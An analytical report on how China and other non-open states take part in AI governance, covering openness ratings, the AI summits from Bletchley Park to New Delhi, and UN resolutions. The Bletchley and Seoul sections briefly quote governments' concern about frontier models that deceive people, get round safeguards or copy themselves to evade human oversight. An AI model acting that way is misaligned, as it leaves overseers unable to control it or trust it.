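# China and other non-open societies in global AI governance dialogues

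## What a non-open society is, and where AI governance is discussed

Global AI governance is the effort by governments, companies and scientists to agree on rules for artificial intelligence that hold across borders. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because an accident or misuse could cause harm beyond the country that built the model. Some of the states that matter most to these rules have closed political systems, and China is the most important of them.

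Suppose a group of governments agrees that every company with a frontier model must test it for dangerous abilities and report serious accidents. If China stays out, the rule misses a leading developer. Ren (2025), in *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance*, puts China at or near the forefront in many areas of AI. DeepSeek-R1, a model released by a Chinese company in 2025, is open-source, so people elsewhere can run it whatever their own governments have agreed. If China joins, the rule covers its companies, but the other governments then depend partly on the Chinese government's assurance that the companies obey it. In a freer country, a newspaper might print what a ministry had hidden, or an opposition party might force an inquiry. Chinese citizens cannot freely question their government like this, so a false assurance could go unchallenged for a long time.

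### Open and closed societies

A non-open society, or closed political system, is a state without free competition for power, a free press or independent civic groups. The philosopher Henri Bergson contrasted open and closed societies in the 1930s, and Karl Popper made the contrast famous in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he considered a contribution to the war against fascism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, democratic Athens was the first open society because Athenians were the first to critically examine their own institutions and traditions. Popper's example of a closed society was Sparta, which practiced censorship, limited contact with foreigners and controlled its citizens almost totally.

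Popper also asked how to design institutions so that even bad rulers cannot do too much harm. *The Open Society Revisited* (2025), a review of this literature, bases its test of openness on that idea. By this test, a society is open to the degree that its institutions guarantee scrutiny of those in power, whether or not officeholders want to tolerate it, through courts that governments obey and a press they leave alone. Wealth and trade are not enough to make a society open. China and Russia now trade with the whole world without having become open, although Popper expected commerce to open closed societies.

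The same review calls China and Russia "illiberal, rather than closed societies in Popper's sense", since both permit some civil liberties. This is a fair point and a reason to prefer the clumsier term "non-open". China's AI companies compete with one another, its scientists publish, and its officials and experts argue about how to regulate AI. But people outside the government have no way to check its power and survive politically.

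Governments adopted the phrase in 2021, when the G7's seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) signed the *2021 Open Societies Statement* with the European Union, Australia, India, South Korea and South Africa. The signatories affirm free and fair elections, freedom of expression, independent courts and room for civil society, and they promise to make the design and use of new technologies reflect their shared values. Their list is much wider than Popper's and includes gender equality, social inclusion and open markets. The statement sets no threshold that a state must meet to sign. According to Digital Watch's *G7 signs Open Societies Statement on freedom of expression*, earlier drafts condemned internet shutdowns outright, but the drafters settled for naming "politically motivated" shutdowns as a threat in order to secure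 India's signature.

### How observers measure openness

The two dominant ratings of how free or democratic countries are come from Freedom House and V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy). Freedom House, an American non-profit, gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and up to 60 for civil liberties, and classes it as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. *Freedom in the World 2026* (Baker and Vaughan, 2026) summarises the latest edition, which covers calendar year 2025. V-Dem, whose institute is at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts and sorts countries into four classes, from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive, while electoral autocracies hold them but lack sufficient freedoms to make them meaningful.

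The table combines the scores in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* with the classes in V-Dem's yearly survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

| State | Freedom House total (of 100) | Political rights (of 40) | Civil liberties (of 60) | Freedom House status | V-Dem class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | −2 | 11 | Not Free | Closed autocracy |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | 1 | 8 | Not Free | Closed autocracy |
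| Russia | 12 | 4 | 8 | Not Free | Electoral autocracy |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 5 | 13 | Not Free | Closed autocracy |
| Vietnam | 20 | 4 | 16 | Not Free | Closed autocracy |
| India | 62 | 31 | 31 | Partly Free | Electoral autocracy |

(China's score for political rights can fall below zero because Freedom House deducts points where a government deliberately changes the ethnic make-up of a territory.)

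Freedom House and V-Dem rank some countries differently. Freedom House scores Russia below the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but V-Dem places it one class above them because it holds nominally multiparty elections. V-Dem puts India in the same class as Russia, though India scores fifty points higher with Freedom House.

India's classification is disputed. According to V-Dem, as quoted by The Wire, India entered the "grey zone" around the line between democracy and autocracy in 2015, where the margin of error leaves a country's class uncertain. It crossed the line within that zone in 2017 and was a confirmed electoral autocracy by 2019. India's government rejects such verdicts. Scroll.in's *Foreign minister rejects reports questioning democracy in India* quotes the minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissing their source as a "set of self-appointed custodians of the world".

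Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators raise a more useful objection. In a commentary printed with the 2026 report, they call the breakpoints between the classes "arbitrary". The classes divide a continuous index, so two countries in the same class may differ more than two countries on either side of a breakpoint. Open Magazine's *Assembly Elections 2026* (2026) uses this commentary to dismiss measuring democracy at all, but the four investigators rate the quality of the data as very high and object to how the report groups it and words its conclusions. Mathrubhumi reported that India scored 0.38 on the electoral index for 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V-Dem does not mark the country as a grey-zone case. The dispute over India's class is therefore partly about its score and partly about where the breakpoint belongs.

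The scores of open societies also change. Nord and colleagues no longer classified the United States as a liberal democracy for 2025, for the first time in over fifty years, after its score on the liberal index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year.

China sits near the bottom of both scales, and no plausible change of thresholds would lift it out of the lowest class. The classification of India, or of Singapore with a Freedom House score of 48, does depend on who sets the thresholds. It's probably better, then, to treat openness as a matter of degree and to ask more narrowly whether anyone inside each country can check the government's claims about its AI, publish what they find and contradict those claims.

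### Who speaks for China

Several bodies speak for China on AI, with unequal weight. The party leadership sets the direction. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) treats Xi Jinping's speeches as an authoritative source of general policy, although Xi takes no direct part in day-to-day policymaking. The foreign ministry and its ambassadors present China's position abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has issued the main binding rules for companies at home, including those on recommendation algorithms (2021), deepfakes (2022) and generative AI (2023). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for developing the industry, and the Ministry of Commerce for trade, including export controls. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe policymaking among these bodies and the experts around them as "highly contested".

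Little of that contest comes up in international talks. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a column from late 2023, Huang traces two points through a series of Chinese statements. In a November 2022 paper, China's foreign ministry called for regulation suited to "national conditions" and denounced the obstruction of other countries' technological development. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, repeated both points in the Security Council in July 2023. That October, two weeks before the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that turned the first point into a principle of national sovereignty. The initiative also gave all countries an equal right to develop AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The foreign ministry was still using nearly the same wording in September 2025.

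Diplomats everywhere repeat their governments' lines, so the repetition alone proves little. But a Chinese delegate who departs from these formulas is departing from Xi's own words, and has no rival party or independent parliament to appeal to at home. It seems safe to infer that such delegates have little room to improvise, and that a foreign negotiator who wants a different answer has to wait for Beijing to change the official wording.

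The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so when Xi calls for AI that is *anquan*, he can be referring to national security as well as to whether a model works properly. Huang noticed that the official English version of the 2023 initiative used "security" where earlier statements had "safety". A foreign delegation may therefore think it has agreed with China on AI safety when the Chinese text also covers protecting the state.

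### Four kinds of forum

A forum here means any standing or repeated meeting, official or unofficial, where people discuss AI governance. Ren sorts China's participation by who convenes the forum: international organisations and groupings, the AI summits and the G20, and talks with single countries. Sorting forums by who may attend is more useful for studying non-open societies.

A universal forum admits every state. The main one for AI is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly set up in its *Terms of reference and modalities* resolution (2025). It covers only civilian uses of AI. UN News (2025) reported that its launch gave all 193 UN members, for the first time, a say in how international AI governance develops. China has long said it prefers the UN. One practical reason, according to Huang, is that developing countries have more influence there than in the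 G7 or the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich market economies.

A like-minded forum admits members based on shared political values or alliance. The signatories of the Open Societies Statement are a clear example, although India's inclusion shows that members can interpret "shared values" loosely when they want a particular partner to take part.

Bilateral talks need only two willing governments, and neither has to approve of the other's political system. This makes such talks a natural place to agree on an incident channel, through which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident.

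Expert forums admit people as individuals. The UN's new scientific panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. In track two dialogues, experts and former officials talk without negotiating for their governments. Both let scientists from closed states speak where their governments would not, or would not yet. But neither can protect them when they go home, and a scientist who depends on a state university or grant may well keep that in mind when speaking.

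| Kind of forum | Example | China | Russia | Saudi Arabia and the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | UN Global Dialogue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Like-minded | Signatories of the Open Societies Statement | No | No | No |
| Bilateral | Talks between two governments | Yes, including with the United States | If a partner agrees | If a partner agrees |
| Expert | UN scientific panel, track two dialogues | Individuals only | Individuals only | Individuals only |

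The "No" in the second row applies only to that group, and other forums of like-minded countries set their own terms. Some meetings don't fit into one kind, such as AI summits, where the host decides whom to invite. China has also proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

### What "taking part" can mean

Journalists often write that a country has "joined" an AI agreement, and this can mean that it attended a meeting, endorsed a text, is bound by a rule or complies with it.

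Attending the Global Dialogue commits a government to little, because the meeting closes with a summary that its two co-chairs write and no delegation has to sign. Endorsing a non-binding text is a political commitment at most, and sometimes barely that. The General Assembly adopted the resolution behind the Dialogue without a vote in August 2025, so no state had to declare itself for or against. Open societies also withhold support. In September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch, the United States opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance in the Security Council, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*.

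A state takes on legal obligations by ratifying a treaty and imposes them on its companies by passing laws. A declaration that China endorses abroad therefore places no legal duty on a Chinese developer until a domestic authority turns it into a rule with penalties.

Complying means doing what the text asks. A government can do the other three without complying, or comply without doing them. In 2021 China endorsed a text from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, that called for an end to mass surveillance. In Huang's reading, the pledge would have banned China's own AI practices. China's 2022 rules, meanwhile, require providers to label deepfakes as synthetic, whether or not China has promised any foreign government that it would require this.

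Outsiders can usually see who attended a meeting, who signed a text and which laws a state has passed. Compliance is harder to see, especially when it concerns what a company did inside its own laboratory. In an open society, journalists, courts and campaigners do some of that checking, and foreign governments can use what they find. Foreign governments dealing with China have to check compliance another way or trust that promises are being kept.

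## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits are a series of international meetings that the British government started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Because the host controls the invitations and much of the agenda, China's place in the series has depended on British, Korean, French and Indian officials as well as on Beijing.

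### The argument over inviting China

By 19 September 2023 the British government had invited China to its AI summit, according to LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023). The timing was awkward because police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, one of several security disputes that had strained relations with Beijing. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, pointed out that China was one of the leading nations in AI.

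The best-known objection came from Liz Truss, who had briefly been prime minister the year before. A week before the summit, she wrote to her successor and fellow Conservative, Rishi Sunak, that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* reported that she asked him to withdraw it. She argued that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a meeting. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* reported that she also accused China of having "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions".

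In a further passage quoted in the trade-press article *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, Truss wrote that the Chinese government saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", so talks would start from incompatible purposes. As a precedent, she cited the 2020 decision by Oliver Dowden, by now deputy prime minister in Sunak's cabinet, to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. She wanted Britain to work with its allies rather than with China.

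Many people besides Liz Truss criticised Sunak's invitation to China, including some in his own party, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that critics had likened the invitation to "appeasement".

Sunak answered in a speech on 26 October, which the government published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but said no AI strategy could be serious without "at least trying" to engage all the leading AI powers. This is a modest claim, since it doesn't depend on China keeping its word. In an interview that NBC DFW carried on the summit's first day, Michelle Donelan, the technology minister, compared AI to climate change, where countries that act alone will not get the result they want.

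Truss and Sunak were partly talking about different things. Her point about broken promises matters most for an agreement in which a government promises to do something burdensome and can hide whether it has done it, whereas Sunak was inviting China to a conversation. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post accepted both positions, saying that Truss's prediction "may well be true" but that Britain was still right to try to build a consensus on the risks.

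### The session Britain did not list China as attending

China openly took part in the first day of the two-day summit. Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary. He said China was willing to communicate more about the safe use of AI and to help build an "open, fair, and effective" international framework, Gale and Xing (2023) reported in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* for the state newspaper China Daily.

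On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller meeting. *Safety Testing* (2023), the government's record of it, lists ten companies, the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and none was Chinese.

The Japan Times (2023) reported that Wu's ministry said on the Friday that he had attended Thursday's ministerial meeting. Britain had not listed him, however, and he was missing from the official handshakes and group photograph. Britain declined to explain. Dowden had said the day before that Britain was holding some sessions for "like-minded countries", where a Chinese delegation might be out of place. Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* gives two other possible reasons: China did not back that day's agreement on testing AI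 models, and Wu was junior to the other participants. The South China Morning Post article mentions a public meeting on safety and security risks that Britain did not invite Chinese officials to.

It's unclear whether China refused the testing agreement or the British never seriously sought its support. Wu's ministry declined to say why China had not agreed. Only a refusal would be evidence about China's willingness to accept outside testing.

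"Like-minded" was also a rather loose term here. The list included Singapore, which Freedom House rates as only partly free, but not India, which scores higher and had signed the Open Societies Statement.

### What governments agreed in the Bletchley Declaration

The British government published the main text from the first summit as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed it, including China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

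The declaration opens with goals that few governments would dispute. It says AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and should help with health, education, clean energy and the UN's development goals. It then lists everyday concerns such as bias, privacy and deceptive content.

The new material begins by defining frontier AI as general-purpose models, and some harmful narrow systems, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition includes no test score or amount of computing power that would settle whether a particular model counts.

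The governments then describe two sources of danger from frontier AI. These are intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might do what nobody wanted and people might fail to stop it. They say they are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI amplifying disinformation. They accept that nobody fully understands these models' capabilities, and that the most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident.

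The Chinese, American and European governments all endorsed this passage in November 2023, which is remarkable because loss of control over AI had been a fairly specialised worry. Afterwards, none of the three could easily dismiss it as a Western fantasy or a pretext. But they did not agree on how likely such a catastrophe is, or on how capable a model would have to be before a company should stop developing it.

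The clause on cooperation gives each state wide discretion. Governments may classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and the agenda near the end uses a similar phrase. The qualifiers "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" together occur five times. The wording resembles China's call, a year earlier, for regulation suited to "national conditions", but this doesn't show that China proposed it. The same paragraph asks for "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, and governments that wanted light rules at home had their own reasons to want flexibility.

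Under the Bletchley Declaration, developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations. But the governments only "encourage" them to be open, in a "context-appropriate" way, about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. A company could comply by publishing a page of generalities, and it doesn't have to show test results to its own government or a foreign one.

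In the closing paragraphs, the governments say they will identify risks of shared concern and build a shared scientific understanding of them, which is the aim of the International AI Safety Report that came out of the summit. They also say they will develop "respective" policies at home, support a research network on frontier safety and meet again in 2024.

The declaration mentions human rights three times. The governments welcome efforts to protect "human rights and fundamental freedoms", want AI to help people enjoy human rights through public services, and put rights first in a list of matters that need to "be addressed". These passages name no abuse and give nobody a duty, and the declaration doesn't mention surveillance or democracy. A government that uses AI to watch its critics could therefore sign without admitting to anything, so the declaration did nothing about the oppression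 Truss had complained of. Her prediction that China would not keep its promises is hard to test because the text requires so little that a government would find it hard to break.

### Seoul: more detail, without China

The Seoul summit produced separate statements from leaders and from ministers, and China endorsed neither of them.

The same ten countries and the EU that took part in the Bletchley testing session issued the leaders' text, *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), and an annex on safety science, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The like-minded participants in that session had become a fairly stable inner group. Their leaders wrote that they wanted "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights", which is more explicit about political systems than anything in the Bletchley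 Declaration and which China would have found hard to sign.

The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the most specific of the summit texts on frontier risk. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to "non-state actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds, the levels of capability at which the risk would be severe unless reduced, and had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. They also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting credible outside evaluation of dangerous models.

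In its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the British government wrote that representatives of China's government, civil society, universities and leading companies had attended the Seoul summit in person, and that China had taken part in that day's discussion of AI safety. A Chinese company also signed a set of voluntary safety commitments at the summit. The press release does not explain why the Chinese government is missing from the list of signatories.

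China's closed political system cannot fully explain why it did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement, because the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which has the same Freedom House score as China, both signed. The statement mentions human rights and refers to international human rights law "in accordance with each state's obligations", but it leaves out the leaders' phrase about democratic values. Perhaps China disliked the thresholds or the outside evaluations, or did not want to join a process that a like-minded group had shaped the day before. Brazil and Ireland, which had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Seoul list, so a country's absence does not always mean a dispute over safety.

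### Paris: China signs and the United States refuses

The positions reversed in Paris, where China signed the final statement along with around 60 other countries and the United States and Britain did not, Hong Kong's public broadcaster reported (RTHK, 2025). China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier who far outranked Wu. Zhang offered cooperation on security and spoke of "a community with a shared future for mankind", a standard phrase in Xi's foreign policy.

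Counts of the signatories differ slightly. The Law Gazette counted 60 national governments plus the EU and the African Union, while Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, counted 57 states and international bodies. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the French presidency said more countries could sign in the hours after the event.

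The signatories wanted AI to be "human rights-based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". China endorsed this wording on human rights and the United States declined to, which illustrates how little signing a generally worded statement reveals about a government.

Baroness Twycross, a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, explained in a letter why Britain had not signed the declaration (Twycross, 2025). She wrote that the government had agreed with much of it, but objected that the text did not give "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain may also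 have been reluctant to sign without the Americans, although no minister gave that as a reason.

The US government did not explain itself at the time, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, records wide speculation that the new Trump administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusivity. Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit is better evidence of what the administration wanted. He said "I am not here to talk about AI safety" and then attacked burdensome regulation. He also warned that cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported.

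Britain and the United States seem to have refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. Britain thought the statement too weak on security, while the United States was suspicious of international rules in general. The British complaint also suggests that governments had made little or no progress on the Seoul thresholds, because a statement that specified when a model gives too much help with biological weapons would have been hard to fault for avoiding national security.

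Tasioulas and colleagues, who work on AI ethics at Oxford, welcomed the move away from the earlier summits' focus on "AI safety" but regretted that the Paris summit had missed an opportunity for global governance.

### New Delhi: almost everyone signs

The New Delhi summit's declaration had wider support than those from earlier summits but less about the dangers of AI. India published it late on Saturday 21 February 2026, a day later than most people expected, and both the United States and China endorsed it (Fortune, 2026).

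IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 endorsing countries and organisations on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. An Indian embassy's copy of the declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Two of the 89 are organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, so the final 91 should include 89 countries. The countries include Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar, none of which was on the Bletchley or Seoul lists.

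The declaration has seven themes, including access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. Under most themes, the governments "take note" of a voluntary scheme, such as a charter for spreading access to AI or a handbook on training workers. They promise to respect "national sovereignty", also a principle in Xi's 2023 initiative.

In a short passage on security, the governments recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" and of voluntary measures led by industry, and they note that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. The words "risk", "safety" and "rights" do not appear in the declaration. Dawn reported that critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public.

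This table compares the five main texts.

| Text | Endorsers | Catastrophic risk | Rights | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; China and the US both endorsed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Human rights, in general terms | Shared research; another meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; the US but not China | No specific danger named | Human rights, rule of law and "democratic values" | Cooperation among safety institutes |
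| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; the US but not China | "Severe risks" from weapons and loss of oversight | Human rights and international human rights law | Proposals for thresholds before Paris, as an "ambition" |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries; China but not the US | General wording on "safe, secure" AI | "Human rights-based" AI | No deadline for thresholds |
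| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations; China and the US both endorsed | None | None | Voluntary schemes only |

### Did wider participation weaken the safety content?

The table seems to suggest that including more closed societies weakened the summit texts. Three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one, several of the newcomers have closed political systems, and the references to catastrophic risks disappeared between the two. A plausible mechanism is that if every government has to accept every sentence, the most reluctant one decides how strong the sentence can be.

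This explanation is doubtful because China accepted strong wording at the first summit. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed the Bletchley Declaration, the only one of the five texts that contains the word "catastrophic". China had also endorsed human rights wording at Bletchley and in Paris, so Indian officials probably did not have to delete such wording to get its signature.

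Russia, Iran or Cuba might have objected where China did not, but much larger groups had agreed on more. The UN General Assembly, where all three have seats, had just adopted by consensus a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In their Seoul declaration, the leaders praised the resolution and credited it with establishing a worldwide understanding that AI needs safeguards.

On 10 February, more than a week before the summit, officials in Brussels circulated a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration to EU governments (Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026)). The draft matches the final version almost word for word, with "A", "B" and "C" in place of the endorsers' names. It already omitted frontier risks, so no delegation can have removed them in New Delhi. The late publication probably had more to do with collecting endorsements than with changing the text.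 Still, Indian officials may have written a mild draft because they expected a long list of signatories. Ruling that out would require a record of the earlier negotiations.

The rival explanation is that the hosts and the US government changed the summits' agenda, and there is direct evidence for this. France replaced "safety" in the summit's title with "action", which India then replaced with "impact". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi meeting as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits, and says India wanted to present itself as a counterweight to the United States and China. A large developing country has obvious reasons to care more about cheap access to AI than about dangerous models it does not build. In Paris, Vance had said he was not there to discuss safety. The United States declined to endorse the Paris text, which mentioned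 human rights, but a year later endorsed the New Delhi text, which did not. That fits the idea that Indian officials wanted to bring the Americans back, although nobody involved has confirmed it.

The behaviour of the open societies also counts against the dilution claim. Britain complained that the Paris statement was too weak, and it could not have blamed China for the American position. The vocabulary in London was changing too. Twycross's letter refers several times to AI "security" but never to "AI safety".

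The evidence better supports a narrower version of the claim. China did not endorse any of the summit texts that went into detail about testing or thresholds, which were the Bletchley agreement on model testing, the Seoul statement on safety science and the Seoul ministerial statement. The fairest comparison is between the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, and the more specific Seoul ministerial statement, which it did not. Nearly the same number of countries signed each, six months apart and under the same US administration. This is what one would expect if China accepts general warnings but avoids procedures that outsiders could use to inspect its companies.

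This is only one comparison, though, and governments also had six more months to work out what they wanted. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed the detailed text, so having a closed government did not in itself keep a country from signing. It isn't known whether China refused these texts or had no real chance to shape them, so one can't conclude from this pattern that China would block thresholds in a larger group.

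The available evidence suggests that frontier risk dropped off the agenda after 2024 more because of the hosts and the change of government in Washington than because more participants were invited. If so, excluding China from Paris or New Delhi would not have restored the safety content. None of the four summits solved the separate problem of turning a warning into a threshold that China also accepts.

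### Geneva and after

The next summit may help to distinguish between the two explanations. Switzerland will host it in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities, prosperity through AI and the technology's "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading the preparations. Governments, companies, researchers and civil groups can take part in consultations before the summit. Swiss officials told ThePrint that they chose the summit's name to fit the ideals of inclusivity and neutrality.

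The Swiss have therefore put safety back on the programme while aiming for wide attendance. If the Geneva statement sets thresholds or names dangers and China signs it, the dilution claim will look weak. If the statement still omits safety content, the result will be harder to interpret, because the American position has hardly softened. In November 2026 President Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

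The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, as Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported. The country will be the first host in the series that V-Dem classes as a closed autocracy, and its government will decide which other governments, companies and campaigners to invite.

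## United Nations resolutions, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

As UN members, China, Russia and Iran have seats in the General Assembly, whereas they can attend an AI summit only if the host invites them. Each of the 193 member states has one vote, whatever its size or political system, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations.

The Assembly adopts a resolution by consensus if no state asks for a vote. Any state can demand a recorded vote, which shows how each government voted and usually requires a majority to pass the resolution. No state has a veto in the Assembly, but a government that dislikes a sentence can threaten to break the consensus, and sponsors who want to show that all states agree may then soften the sentence.

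### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one in July, and each country backed the other's. The American text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, had more than 120 co-sponsors. According to remarks the U.S. Department of State published later that year, all UN members adopted it by consensus. The Chinese text, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, had more than 140 co-sponsors and also passed by consensus.

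Both resolutions cover only non-military AI. The American one is firmer on rights. In it, governments call on one another to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to people's rights. Taken literally, this could rule out much police surveillance in closed states, but the resolution names no systems or states, and each government judges its own conduct.

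The Chinese resolution also mentions human rights, but most of its requests concern capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions they need to use and regulate AI. The resolution also asks for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". A Chinese diplomat could cite that phrase to oppose American limits on selling advanced chips to China, although the resolution doesn't mention those limits.

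Each government probably gave up little by supporting the other's resolution. The American resolution was non-binding and promoted the use of AI for development, a subject on which China wants the support of poorer countries. In July, American diplomats would have found it awkward to oppose a Chinese resolution to help those countries, especially one that repeated their own phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy".

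China's partners have since put more emphasis on sovereignty. In Geneva in July 2026, Zambia's ambassador spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, through which China offers help to other countries. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session, records the group's view that countries may choose paths "suited to their national conditions". The group also wanted developers to obey the data and information-security laws of the countries where people use their products. In a closed state, those laws may include censorship, which a foreign developer would have to help enforce. The speech did not mention human rights, but it asked countries to share risk-assessment tools and safety-testing data, a more concrete safety request than any in the New Delhi Declaration.

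### From consensus to a recorded vote

In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which they promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both by resolution in August 2025.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records what the main blocs wanted. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the UN's large bloc of developing countries, stressed sovereignty, equity and capacity-building. He or she said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, said the EU had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence and the inclusion of people outside government in the Dialogue.

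The voting record of the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025) confirms that the United States let this resolution pass without a vote. At the same meeting it demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against, so it was willing to oppose a resolution alone, but not yet one on AI.

In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 people whom Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed for the scientific panel. The United States had demanded a recorded vote on the list, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. WTOP (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China.

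| Decision | Date | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American resolution on trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Consensus | Proposed it | Supported it |
| Chinese resolution on capacity-building | July 2024 | Consensus | Supported it | Proposed it |
| Resolution creating the panel and the Dialogue | August 2025 | Without a vote | Did not ask for a vote | Welcomed it |
| Appointment of the panel's 40 members | February 2026 | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Against | In favour |

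### What the United States objects to

Before the February vote, the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also warned it against trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

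In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The United States repeated the phrase that year in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where it called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". Kratsios said much the same at the New Delhi summit (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The next day, India published a declaration that the US government endorsed.

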